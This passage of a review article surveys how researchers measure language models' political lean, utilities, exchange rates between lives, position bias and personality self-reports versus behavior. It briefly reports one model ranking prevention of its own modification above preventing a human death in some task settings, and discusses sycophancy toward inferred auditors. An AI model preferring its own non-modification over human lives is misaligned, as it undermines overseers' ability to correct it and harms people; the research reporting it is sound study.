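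Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for a stable political lean in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, sampling 300 combinations of features such as language, instructions and answer labels. They also balanced all four arrangements of labels and contents, as in the example of tea and coffee. A model that always picked the first answer would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end in the test's standard order, regardless of the propositions, but would score at the center with the four arrangements balanced.

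A result near the center may therefore come from a model that ignores the propositions. This seems true of the smallest Gemma model, whose answers pointed left or libertarian 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The largest Gemma model's answers pointed left on 71% of economic propositions and libertarian on 70% of social ones. The larger models leaned toward the libertarian left on average, but changing only the language often moved their coordinates by about 0.5 to 0.8 points.

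Debevc and colleagues also had the models write an answer in English before choosing an option. Ordinary chat moved the results slightly further toward the libertarian left, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 12 prompts per model allowed an exact comparison. The results showed no sign of the economic shift to the right that Röttger and colleagues found in open answers.

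Two more studies found the overall pattern more stable than single answers. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes changed their vote on a motion when the prompt was reworded, but the models' overall ideological patterns stayed the same. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with several prompting methods. The model's stance never changed in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%).

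A model's political lean can be stable across formats and still depend on the situation. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) finds that six models leaned left on three instruments, but argues that such results partly reflect who the model infers is asking. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and found the usual left lean, but this lean did not predict how nine leading models voted when asked about 48 real Swiss referenda. Two models voted "No" on 83–94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, but a bias toward the word "No" would produce the same votes, because a "No" in a referendum normally keeps things as they are.

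Claims about a single topic are easier to defend than claims about a whole ideology or culture. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by one or two of the six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, for both people and models. A model that resembles Americans in its answers about religion may therefore not resemble them on other subjects. *IssueBench* (2025) measures bias one issue at a time, defining it as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on that issue. It combines 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real requests for writing help, so researchers can check whether a stance recurs across thousands of differently worded requests.

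## Forced choices: preference, indifference or a fixed letter

A survey comparison places a model near some group of people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that a model has a value system of its own, a single scale that covers everything from a free kayak to a human life. They base this on forced choices between pairs of outcomes, and report that larger models' choices fit a single scale better than smaller models' do. On GPT-4o's scale, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

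### From paired choices to a scale of value

The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and gave pairs of them to 23 models. For each pair, they asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that picked the kayak nine times out of ten when it came first and seven when it came second would count as choosing it 80% of the time.

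They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model. In the Bradley–Terry model, each outcome has one fixed score. Here each outcome o has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model predicts that x wins 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected which pairs to ask about, favoring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

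If a single scale underlies a model's choices, utilities fitted to some of those choices should predict the others. These predictions were more accurate for more capable models, meaning those with higher MMLU scores. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, should also be rare. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

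That figure is low, since a model that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The three paired choices among three options can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles. A model that always answered "A" would also produce cycles 25% of the time once the researchers pooled the two orders, because it would have chosen each option in a pair half the time. The largest models must therefore have responded to the content of most pairs.

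But many of the outcomes are easy to rank, such as an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth and ten terabytes of cloud storage. A model that can tell good outcomes from bad ones will put most sets of three in a consistent order. A low cycle rate is also compatible with a model picking the same answer letter every time two outcomes are close. If it always picks x over z and y over z, neither answer to x against y can complete a cycle.

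The claim about lives depends on finer comparisons. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in each country and fitted a curve:

U(N lives in country X) = a·ln(N) + b

Both a and b can differ between countries. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate, meaning the number of lives in the first with the same utility as one life in the second, is e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). With a = 0.5, the rate is about ten to one if b₂ − b₁ is 1.15 and about five to one if it is 0.8. A modest error in the fitted utilities can therefore double or halve the exchange rate.

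### Robustness checks and the defense of pooling

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether prompt format affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked the questions in seven languages, reworded them, changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, and put long extracts from software engineering work before the questions. They also replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". In each case, they report high correlations between the utilities from the different versions.

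These checks are good evidence that the broad ranking does not depend on one layout. They are weaker evidence for the exchange rates, since a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even if similar outcomes switch ranks. They also don't show how much the choices depend on option order, because the standard procedure pools answers from different orders before it fits the utilities.

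A separate appendix shows that even the leading models of the time sometimes gave the same letter after the options were swapped. Where they showed no clear preference, GPT-4o tended toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned strategy for expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a neutral answer. If so, pooling the two orders is the right treatment, because it turns a fixed letter into a 50–50 split.

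In their main example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that it was indifferent at $3,000 and had meaningful preferences above and below that amount.

A simple position bias would produce the same answers. In the earlier two-option model, the first option is chosen in both orders whenever the pull of its position, p, is stronger than the pull of the content, v. GPT-4o's answers at $3,000 therefore show that v was smaller than p, but not that v was zero. GPT-4o might value the car at $2,000 or at $5,000 and still answer "A" both times.

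The published example has only three amounts, and testing more would help separate the two explanations. If $3,000 were worth exactly as much as the car, $3,100 should be worth more, and a model that was only signaling indifference should switch to the money. If the model kept choosing "A" in both orders at every amount from $2,000 to $6,000, it could not be exactly indifferent at all of them.

The second argument for pooling is that it made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. This doesn't show that a fixed letter means indifference. The Thurstonian model has no term for position, so any position effect counts as error, whatever its cause, and averaging over the two orders removes much of that error.

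### Four explanations for a 50% result

A pooled result of 50% has at least four possible explanations. The table shows typical counts for each if a researcher samples 20 answers in each order.

| Explanation | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| A weak leaning toward x | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Two opposed rankings, each used half the time | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
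| Position lock | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |

Researchers can easily detect position lock by reporting the two orders separately, but position lock does not prove that the model is indifferent, as the car example shows.

A researcher needs many more answers to detect a weak leaning than a strong one. With 40 answers, the 95% margin of error around 50% is about 16 percentage points, so the researcher cannot reliably distinguish a true rate of 55% from an even split. Reducing the margin to five points takes nearly 400 answers.

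A model may split its answers between two options because it is indifferent and has no reason to pick either, or because it ranks them one way on some occasions and the opposite way on others. Repeating the question can't distinguish these cases. Evidence for a mixture of rankings has to come from how the model's choices on several pairs relate to one another.

### Adding a neutral answer

Another way to test for indifference is to offer a neutral answer. Khan and colleagues (see the previous section) did this when they had GPT-4o compare the lives of people from different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its ratings produced a ranking of the countries. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for 100% of the pairs.

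This result shows that the ranking depended on the absence of a neutral answer. It does not show how the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* would have changed, because Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of refitting the utilities.

It is also unclear what "no preference" means here. GPT-4o may be indifferent to nationality, in which case the four-point scale turned a slight leaning or a response bias into a ranking. Or it may have learned to say that all lives have equal value, whatever its other answers suggest. Mazeika and colleagues favor the second kind of explanation. They note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, and they regard the pattern of forced choices as more revealing than the denial. The political tests of Röttger and colleagues offer some support for this view, since GPT-4 took no side on any proposition unless the prompt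 pressed it to choose.

A comparison with unequal numbers of lives would help test whether "no preference" means indifference. A model that is indifferent to nationality but cares about the number of lives should prefer saving ten people in one country to saving one in another. If it still answers "no preference", the answer functions as a refusal to compare lives, not as a report that the two outcomes are equally good. Even then, the ranking it gives when forced to choose would not necessarily reflect its real values. A trained reply that recurs whenever the model is free to give it is also a stable pattern, and it may be more relevant for an assistant that can usually decline to choose.

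Some models refuse to choose even when the prompt offers no neutral answer. In tests by Won and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 74 of 720 trials when the researchers prompted it directly, but never when they used the command-line client. In one refusal, it objected that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. In a further test, adding general instructions for an AI agent to the direct prompt cut the refusals from 85 to zero.

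Counting refusals as choices can also create a false position lock. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 replies. The researchers' first scoring program counted any "A" or "B" in these replies as a choice, which made the model appear locked on that dilemma. It no longer appeared locked when the program accepted only replies that began with one of the letters.

### Position lock in nine models

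Won and colleagues examined what happens when researchers summarize such choices in a single number. Their extremity index measures how far a model's pooled choices are from an even split:

extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of answers that favor a given side. A dilemma on which the model chooses that side 93% of the time contributes 0.86, and an even split contributes zero. Each locked dilemma also contributes about zero, so an auditor can't tell from a low index whether the model is neutral or locked.

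The researchers counted a dilemma as locked if the same letter was the majority answer in both orders of the options. Six of the nine models were locked on at most 4 of the 18 dilemmas and had an extremity of at least 0.77. The other three looked uncommitted, and the researchers retested them under different access conditions.

| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct access | Reasoning enabled |
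|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Share locked | 1.00 | not available | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | not available | 0.63 |

These models would have seemed neutral through the original clients. With reasoning enabled, all three usually took a side. Won and colleagues treat the later figures only as evidence that the first ones did not measure values, not as the models' true values.

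Even through the client, Opus 4.8 was more committed on some dilemmas than on others. Its extremity was 0.17 on the 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven, so the overall figure of 0.34 represents neither group well.

Across the nine models, extremity and the share of locked dilemmas had a correlation of −0.986. The researchers stress that this partly follows from how the two measures are defined. If 61% of the dilemmas add almost nothing to extremity, it can't be much higher than 0.39. The correlation would therefore be strongly negative whatever caused the locking.

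Some apparent locks will also occur by chance. If a model flipped a fair coin for every answer, 20 answers in each order would give it a 41.2% chance of a majority for A, the same chance for B, and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The chance that both orders have the same majority letter would be 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus 4.8's 11 are significantly above this level, but Sonnet 5's 9 are not.

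The majority rule also discards information because it treats an 11–9 split the same as a 20–0 split. An indifferent model that chose by coin flip would answer "B" 40 times in a row, as Opus 4.8 did on the fairness dilemma, about once in a trillion attempts. So a lock on one letter can be beyond doubt for a single dilemma even when a model's total is not far above chance.

The evidence that reasoning removes the lock is mixed, although the table might suggest that it does. Opus 4.8's lock and extremity both changed most with the switch to direct access, when reasoning was off in both conditions. Enabling reasoning then reduced the number of locked dilemmas only slightly, from seven to four. Even at the highest setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned before only 17.6% of its answers.

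DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reasoning model, answered "B" 95% of the time when the original client gave it too little room to reason.

Newer models still lock on some dilemmas. In a later test with Korean prompts and reasoning enabled, Claude Opus 5 was locked on 3 of the 18 dilemmas. With English prompts, it was locked on at most one, even at settings where it never reasoned. A researcher who tested only this model in English would have little reason to suspect a problem.

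### Disagreements that survive

If one model favors fairness on a dilemma and another favors the aggregate, position lock can't explain the difference, because a locked model's pooled result is close to 50%. Won and colleagues therefore looked for dilemmas on which two models were on opposite sides of 50%, each more than ten points away from it.

The researchers found many reversals between models. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 took opposite sides on 10 of the 18 dilemmas, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on nine. In comparisons of Grok-3 with five other models, reversals made up 73% to 88% of the total distance between their choices. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 18 dilemmas, and the interval for Grok-3 and Fable 5 runs from 38% to 92%. Models from the same company differed less. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were on opposite sides of 50% on seven dilemmas, but only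 two of these disagreements met the ten-point rule.

The original clients could explain some of the differences, since the researchers used a different one for each company's models. Opus 4.8 reversed its choice on four dilemmas when moved from its client to direct access. The client is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.5 and Grok-3, because GPT-5.5's answers barely changed after the same move and the researchers used Grok-3 directly. Translating the dilemmas into English also reversed between two and six of each model's choices, so a disagreement in Korean may not hold in English.

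### Choices that fit no single ranking

Looking at the two answer orders separately reveals when a model is fixed on one letter, but it does not show that the remaining choices come from one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a set of 50 items. Two tasks required judgments about which joke is funnier and which of two people should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma. The other two had correct answers about which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, presented the options in both orders, and labeled them with randomly chosen letters.

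Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. A result of 75% breaks this rule without creating a cycle, but a result below 50% creates one because the model would then choose z over x more often than not. To see whether random sampling could explain the violations, the researchers simulated choices from a single ranking that fitted the data closely and compared them with the real choices.

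The real violations were larger than the simulated ones, and the difference remained statistically significant in tests of one prompt version and one order at a time, so different wordings or a preference for the first option can't fully explain the violations. Some violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

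The average violation was often small, though. For GPT-OSS-20B on the car dilemmas, it was typically 2.6 percentage points larger than in the simulations, and for OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, it was 9.2 points larger.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the ranking x, y, z in 60% of its answers and z, x, y in the other 40%. It will choose x over y every time, but y over z and x over z only 60% of the time. This breaks the rule, which requires 100% for x over z. Three rankings in equal shares (x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y) produce a full cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. The same kind of cycle can occur when people with consistent preferences vote by majority.

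They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

The weight πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking k, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking. αₖ is the chance that the model picks at random instead of by score. The researchers added it because models often refused hard choices or answered that they were picking randomly. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

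On the car dilemmas, a single ranking was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and it favored children and pregnant women. Describing the human choices took between two and three rankings. The most common human ranking resembled Gemma 4's, while another favored doctors and executives. The estimate for the older Gemma 3 12B was about two rankings, neither of which had a clear moral interpretation.

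If a model does combine several rankings, an average can badly misdescribe it. A model that picks each option in a pair 50% of the time might look indifferent, although each answer reflects a clear preference. Each user would see only one of these answers.

The evidence that this happens is suggestive but not conclusive, because several rankings also appeared in the factual tasks, where they would not reflect different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers attribute these cases to confusion about particular items, which could affect the moral choices as well.

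The mixture does not explain all the violations either. Gemma 4 31B had larger violations on the car dilemmas than GPT-OSS-20B, at 3.3 points, yet the mixture estimate was a single ranking for Gemma and nearly four for GPT-OSS-20B. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the estimate of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B is doubtful. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that random variation shared between comparisons could look like several rankings.

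The violations by themselves also don't refute the Thurstonian model of *Utility Engineering*. Models of this family are bound by the rule only if every item is equally noisy, although Chawla and colleagues state that all of them obey it. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. Then x beats y almost 100% of the time, y beats z 57% of the time, and x beats z only 63% of the time, which breaks the rule even though all three items are on a single scale of value. A Thurstonian model can't produce a full cycle, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so full cycles are stronger evidence against a single scale.

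The two studies' results can both be correct. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* rarely produced cycles when they compared very different outcomes, while much smaller models often gave inconsistent answers about 50 similar people.

### Consistent order, unstable strength

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* helps combine these findings because it tests separately whether models' choices make sense given the content of the options and whether they change with irrelevant features. The prompts described each investment portfolio by its expected return and risk, and none of the twelve models reasoned before answering.

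The models handled the content of the choices very well. They preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, ranked sets of three portfolios consistently, and changed their preferences smoothly as a portfolio gradually improved. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

The models did worst on two tests of irrelevant features. One, described earlier, put the same portfolio under both labels. The other added a third portfolio that was worse than the original two. Adding it should not have changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but it often did.

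The scoring exaggerates the contrast. Most of the content tests are pass or fail, and a model passes if it gives the better portfolio more than half of the probability. The tests of irrelevant features are scored by the size of the effect. A model that gives A 60% and B 40% gets full marks if A is the better portfolio, but only 0.8 out of 1 if the two are identical. A small position effect would lower the score on identical portfolios but rarely change the result of a pass-or-fail test.

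One study models a portfolio's value as V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return, and β measures risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio has a 5% expected return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a 12% expected return and a standard deviation of 20%. In decimals, R is 0.0125 for the first and 0.0544 for the second, so the model should choose the first if its β is above 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. A position effect reverses this choice only if the model's β is close to that threshold, but it changes the apparent strength of preference for every pair.

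The researchers also trained one open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched those levels. Because the right answer was known in advance, which is rare, this shows that forced choices can recover a real preference.

To say that GPT-4o prefers one outcome to another, a researcher needs to know only the order of its preferences. To say that it values human lives at an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, the researcher also needs to know how strong those preferences are, and strength is what irrelevant features changed most easily in the portfolio study. The instability may be smaller or larger for choices about lives, but an exchange rate still needs much stronger evidence than a ranking.

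## What stays stable when format effects are removed

Format effects do not explain every difference between models. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 took opposite sides on ten of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, which position lock cannot produce, and response bias leaves 10–19% of the differences between models on personality scales unexplained. Such a difference supports a persona-level attribution only if it depends on the content of the questions, recurs when the format changes, and predicts something outside the test. A model that rates every statement one point too high fails the first condition. If a model's answers describe it as cautious in every format but it gambles at each opportunity, its self-description is stable but inaccurate.

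### Individual differences in word ratings

The largest test of whether models differ in their response to content comes from Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*. They asked ten open-weight models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales from research on human language, such as how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at temperature 1, which gave about 74.9 million ratings. They then split every rating into parts:

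y = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + ε

μ is the average of all ratings on the scale, and τᵢ is how far the models as a group rate word i above or below that average. Model j's bias, βⱼ, is how much higher or lower it rates all words than the other models do. The idiosyncrasy ιᵢⱼ is how far model j departs from the group on word i in particular, and ε is the variation between repetitions. Kriegmair and Wulff call τ "trait", but it is the models' consensus about a word, not a trait of any model.

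Suppose the average rating on the seven-point scale from feminine to masculine is 4.0, the models as a group rate "engine" 1.0 higher, and one model rates all words 0.3 higher than the others do. That model's expected rating for "engine" is 5.3. If it averages 6.1 over many repetitions, its idiosyncrasy for this word is 0.8. A habit of giving high numbers can't explain the 0.8, because that habit would raise the model's ratings of all words equally.

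Averaged across the scales, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Bias and variation between repetitions made up the rest. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% on the scale for how positive a word is to 34.0% on the gender scale. To check that the analysis did not produce idiosyncrasy artificially, the researchers simulated 100 datasets per scale that contained none. In these datasets, the analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to idiosyncrasy.

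However, the equation removes only a constant shift. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than the others do will rate high words higher and low words lower, and the analysis counts this response style as idiosyncrasy. A further test makes it less likely that the idiosyncrasies are only a response style of this kind. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from idiosyncrasies on the other 13. The model's own idiosyncrasies explained, on average, 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as those of other models. If the models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, all their departures would follow the consensus pattern, and other models' idiosyncrasies would predict a model's departures about as well as its own did.

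This is good evidence of individuality, but not of a trait such as agreeableness. An agreeable respondent leans the same way on many items with related content, such as helping, forgiving and avoiding quarrels, whereas an idiosyncrasy can be any stable pattern, so two models could differ on thousands of words without either being more agreeable. Rating a word also differs from describing or showing how one behaves. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies persist in richer contexts and whether they predict behavior.

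They also did not vary the prompt format. For each scale, only the word in the prompt changed, except in retries after invalid answers. The scale for excitement ran from 1 (excited) to 9 (calm), and some models may have read it backwards. A model that did so would disagree with the consensus on every exciting or calm word, and the analysis would count this as idiosyncrasy. This scale did have the second-highest share of idiosyncrasy, 22.6%, but we can't tell from the study whether the scale's direction was the reason.

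An experiment with several formats could divide ιᵢⱼ into a part that recurs in every format and a part that appears in only one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a similar analysis that treats prompt variants as a source of variance separate from items and repetitions. But its variants all keep the same answer format, so a test for traits would need a wider range of variants.

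### One pattern behind many questionnaires

Even when models respond to content, they may not be responding to the trait the test is named after. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and looked for the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. It accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next combination accounted for 12.0%.

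The combination seems to partly reflect how readily a model claims inner experiences, such as emotions and bodily sensations. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items. A score based on the items where disagreement fell most correlated at 0.864 with the combination. Human raters also judged what 289 of the items were about. Models that agreed with items about inner life tended to score high on the combination, while those that agreed with socially desirable items tended to score low.

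A general habit of agreeing does not fit these results well, because it would make all the items correlate with the combination in the same direction, and items about impulsivity and loneliness correlated in the opposite direction from items about emotional overwhelm. But the six properties that the raters judged explained only 22.1% of the variation between items. A model with a high score on an empathy questionnaire may be more empathetic than other models, or only more willing to agree with statements about feelings.

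### Self-reports and behavior

If a questionnaire score reflects a trait, it should also predict what a model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control, then tested their behavior on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties. A sycophancy test measures whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when it sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

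Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, 64% matched that direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, which changed their self-descriptions far more than their behavior on a sycophancy task. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted whether a model had been given this instruction, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 depending on the instruction's wording. Sycophancy was a weak and inconsistent predictor, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32.

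The results for individual models have a serious weakness. Han and colleagues tested each model 27 times, varying the system prompt, temperature and random seed, and looked for links between its scores and its behavior across runs. If a model's agreeableness were perfectly stable, its scores would differ between runs only because of noise, which would not predict behavior. So the lack of a link within a model doesn't show that more agreeable models behave like less agreeable ones. Human patterns may also be the wrong standard, since an agreeable assistant need not give in to a user on a moral question.

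A newer study, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), avoids both problems. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave its 300 items to 25 models 30 times each and found five reliable factors. He then compared the models' self-reports with 2,500 samples of their open-ended writing, which 151 people and a panel of language models rated.

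The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity was the partial exception at 0.40, but with 25 models the interval for that correlation runs from about zero to 0.69. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's ratings. A study using only model judges could therefore make self-reports look more accurate than they are.

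Self-reports might also fail to predict behavior because a questionnaire and a task measure slightly different things. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reduces this problem by deriving its test scenarios from the questionnaire statements. Across 25 models and four traits, a model's self-report still often failed to predict how its behavior ranked against the other models'.

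### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Forced choices might predict behavior better than self-descriptions, since utilities fitted to them predict other choices so well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether seven models write better when good work leads to an outcome they prefer. The researchers first fitted each model's ranking of outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were lives saved, which differed by religion, nationality or animal species. In the fourth, they were policy proposals.

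The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers ran 8,400 comparisons and tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

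| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Explicit appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

Preferred outcomes had no clear effect for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort had a clear effect for 25. The models were therefore able to write better, and the judges could tell when they did. The harmful outcomes lowered quality, so the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes did not improve the work either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

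This is strong evidence that the utilities do not act as incentives for these writing tasks, but a preference need not be an incentive. A professional translator may care which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for either one. A model may also have no reason to believe that the sponsor exists. The study cites work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference may therefore affect decisions about the preferred thing without affecting the quality of unrelated work.

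Games allow another comparison because their choices have stated payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the final round of several games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the outcomes most consistently for the model's own payoff. The effects of the mismatch on the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

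### The same choice in a different setting

Unlike a line break, a new task or audience can give a model a good reason to change its answer. A person can be blunter with friends than at work and still be blunter than a colleague in both places. A real trait can be expressed more strongly in some situations than in others, but the differences between respondents should largely persist or change predictably.

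*LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked five models to choose between two countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The models made each choice with no stated task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The main analysis used only the choices that stayed the same when the two options swapped places, which were about 80% of the total, so position bias is unlikely to explain the results.

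For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (about 5%), which is the rate expected by chance at a significance threshold of 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with 33 of 60 comparisons significant, even though it is a more capable model.

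The researchers also repeated a smaller version of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The overall order of the outcomes hardly depended on the task, with an average correlation of 0.96, partly because the outcomes ranged from nuclear war to receiving one dollar. Within narrower groups the order was less stable, and 60.8% of outcomes significantly changed rank between at least two tasks. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other tasks.

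Exchange rates were again the least stable result. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five ratios between their utilities was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this spread is probably noise, since five noisy estimates of the same ratio would also differ. Even so, the setting can affect an exchange rate considerably, so a single rate reported without its setting is incomplete.

The models may still have preferences despite these shifts. A model writing a video script speaks as the user, and it may choose what suits the script instead of what it would choose for itself. The study does not distinguish this from a lack of preferences. Every model also ranked countries of the Global South higher, relative to its own average, in the video script and lower when the prompt gave no task. Differences between models can survive if all the models shift by a similar amount. The researchers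 also had nine models write freely on 100 topics and scored the texts for emotions and Big Five traits. The models' order on these scores was partly stable across settings, with an average agreement of 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical orders. But the differences between models were tiny, typically 0.3 percentage points.

### Characters in long conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, an early study of stability across settings, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a questionnaire on ten personal values after short conversations about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem. They measured two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is how consistently one respondent ranks its own values. Rank-order stability is how consistently a group of respondents is ordered on one value, for example whether Gandalf always values tradition more than another character does.

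Without a character to play, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84. The chat version of LLaMA-2-70B reached only 0.47. Kovač and colleagues randomized the order of the answers, but they seem to have used the same order for all five topics in each comparison. If so, a model that always chose the first answer would look perfectly stable, and some of the 0.84 could come from position bias.

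Rank-order stability was much lower. When models played characters from Tolkien's books or real people, it never exceeded 0.50, compared with 0.66 for a group of people between the ages of 20 and 28. For Mixtral playing the Tolkien characters, it fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while ipsative stability did not drop in the same way. The characters were drifting toward the same values. A character's values also only weakly predicted how many coins it gave to a beggar, with correlations below 0.3.

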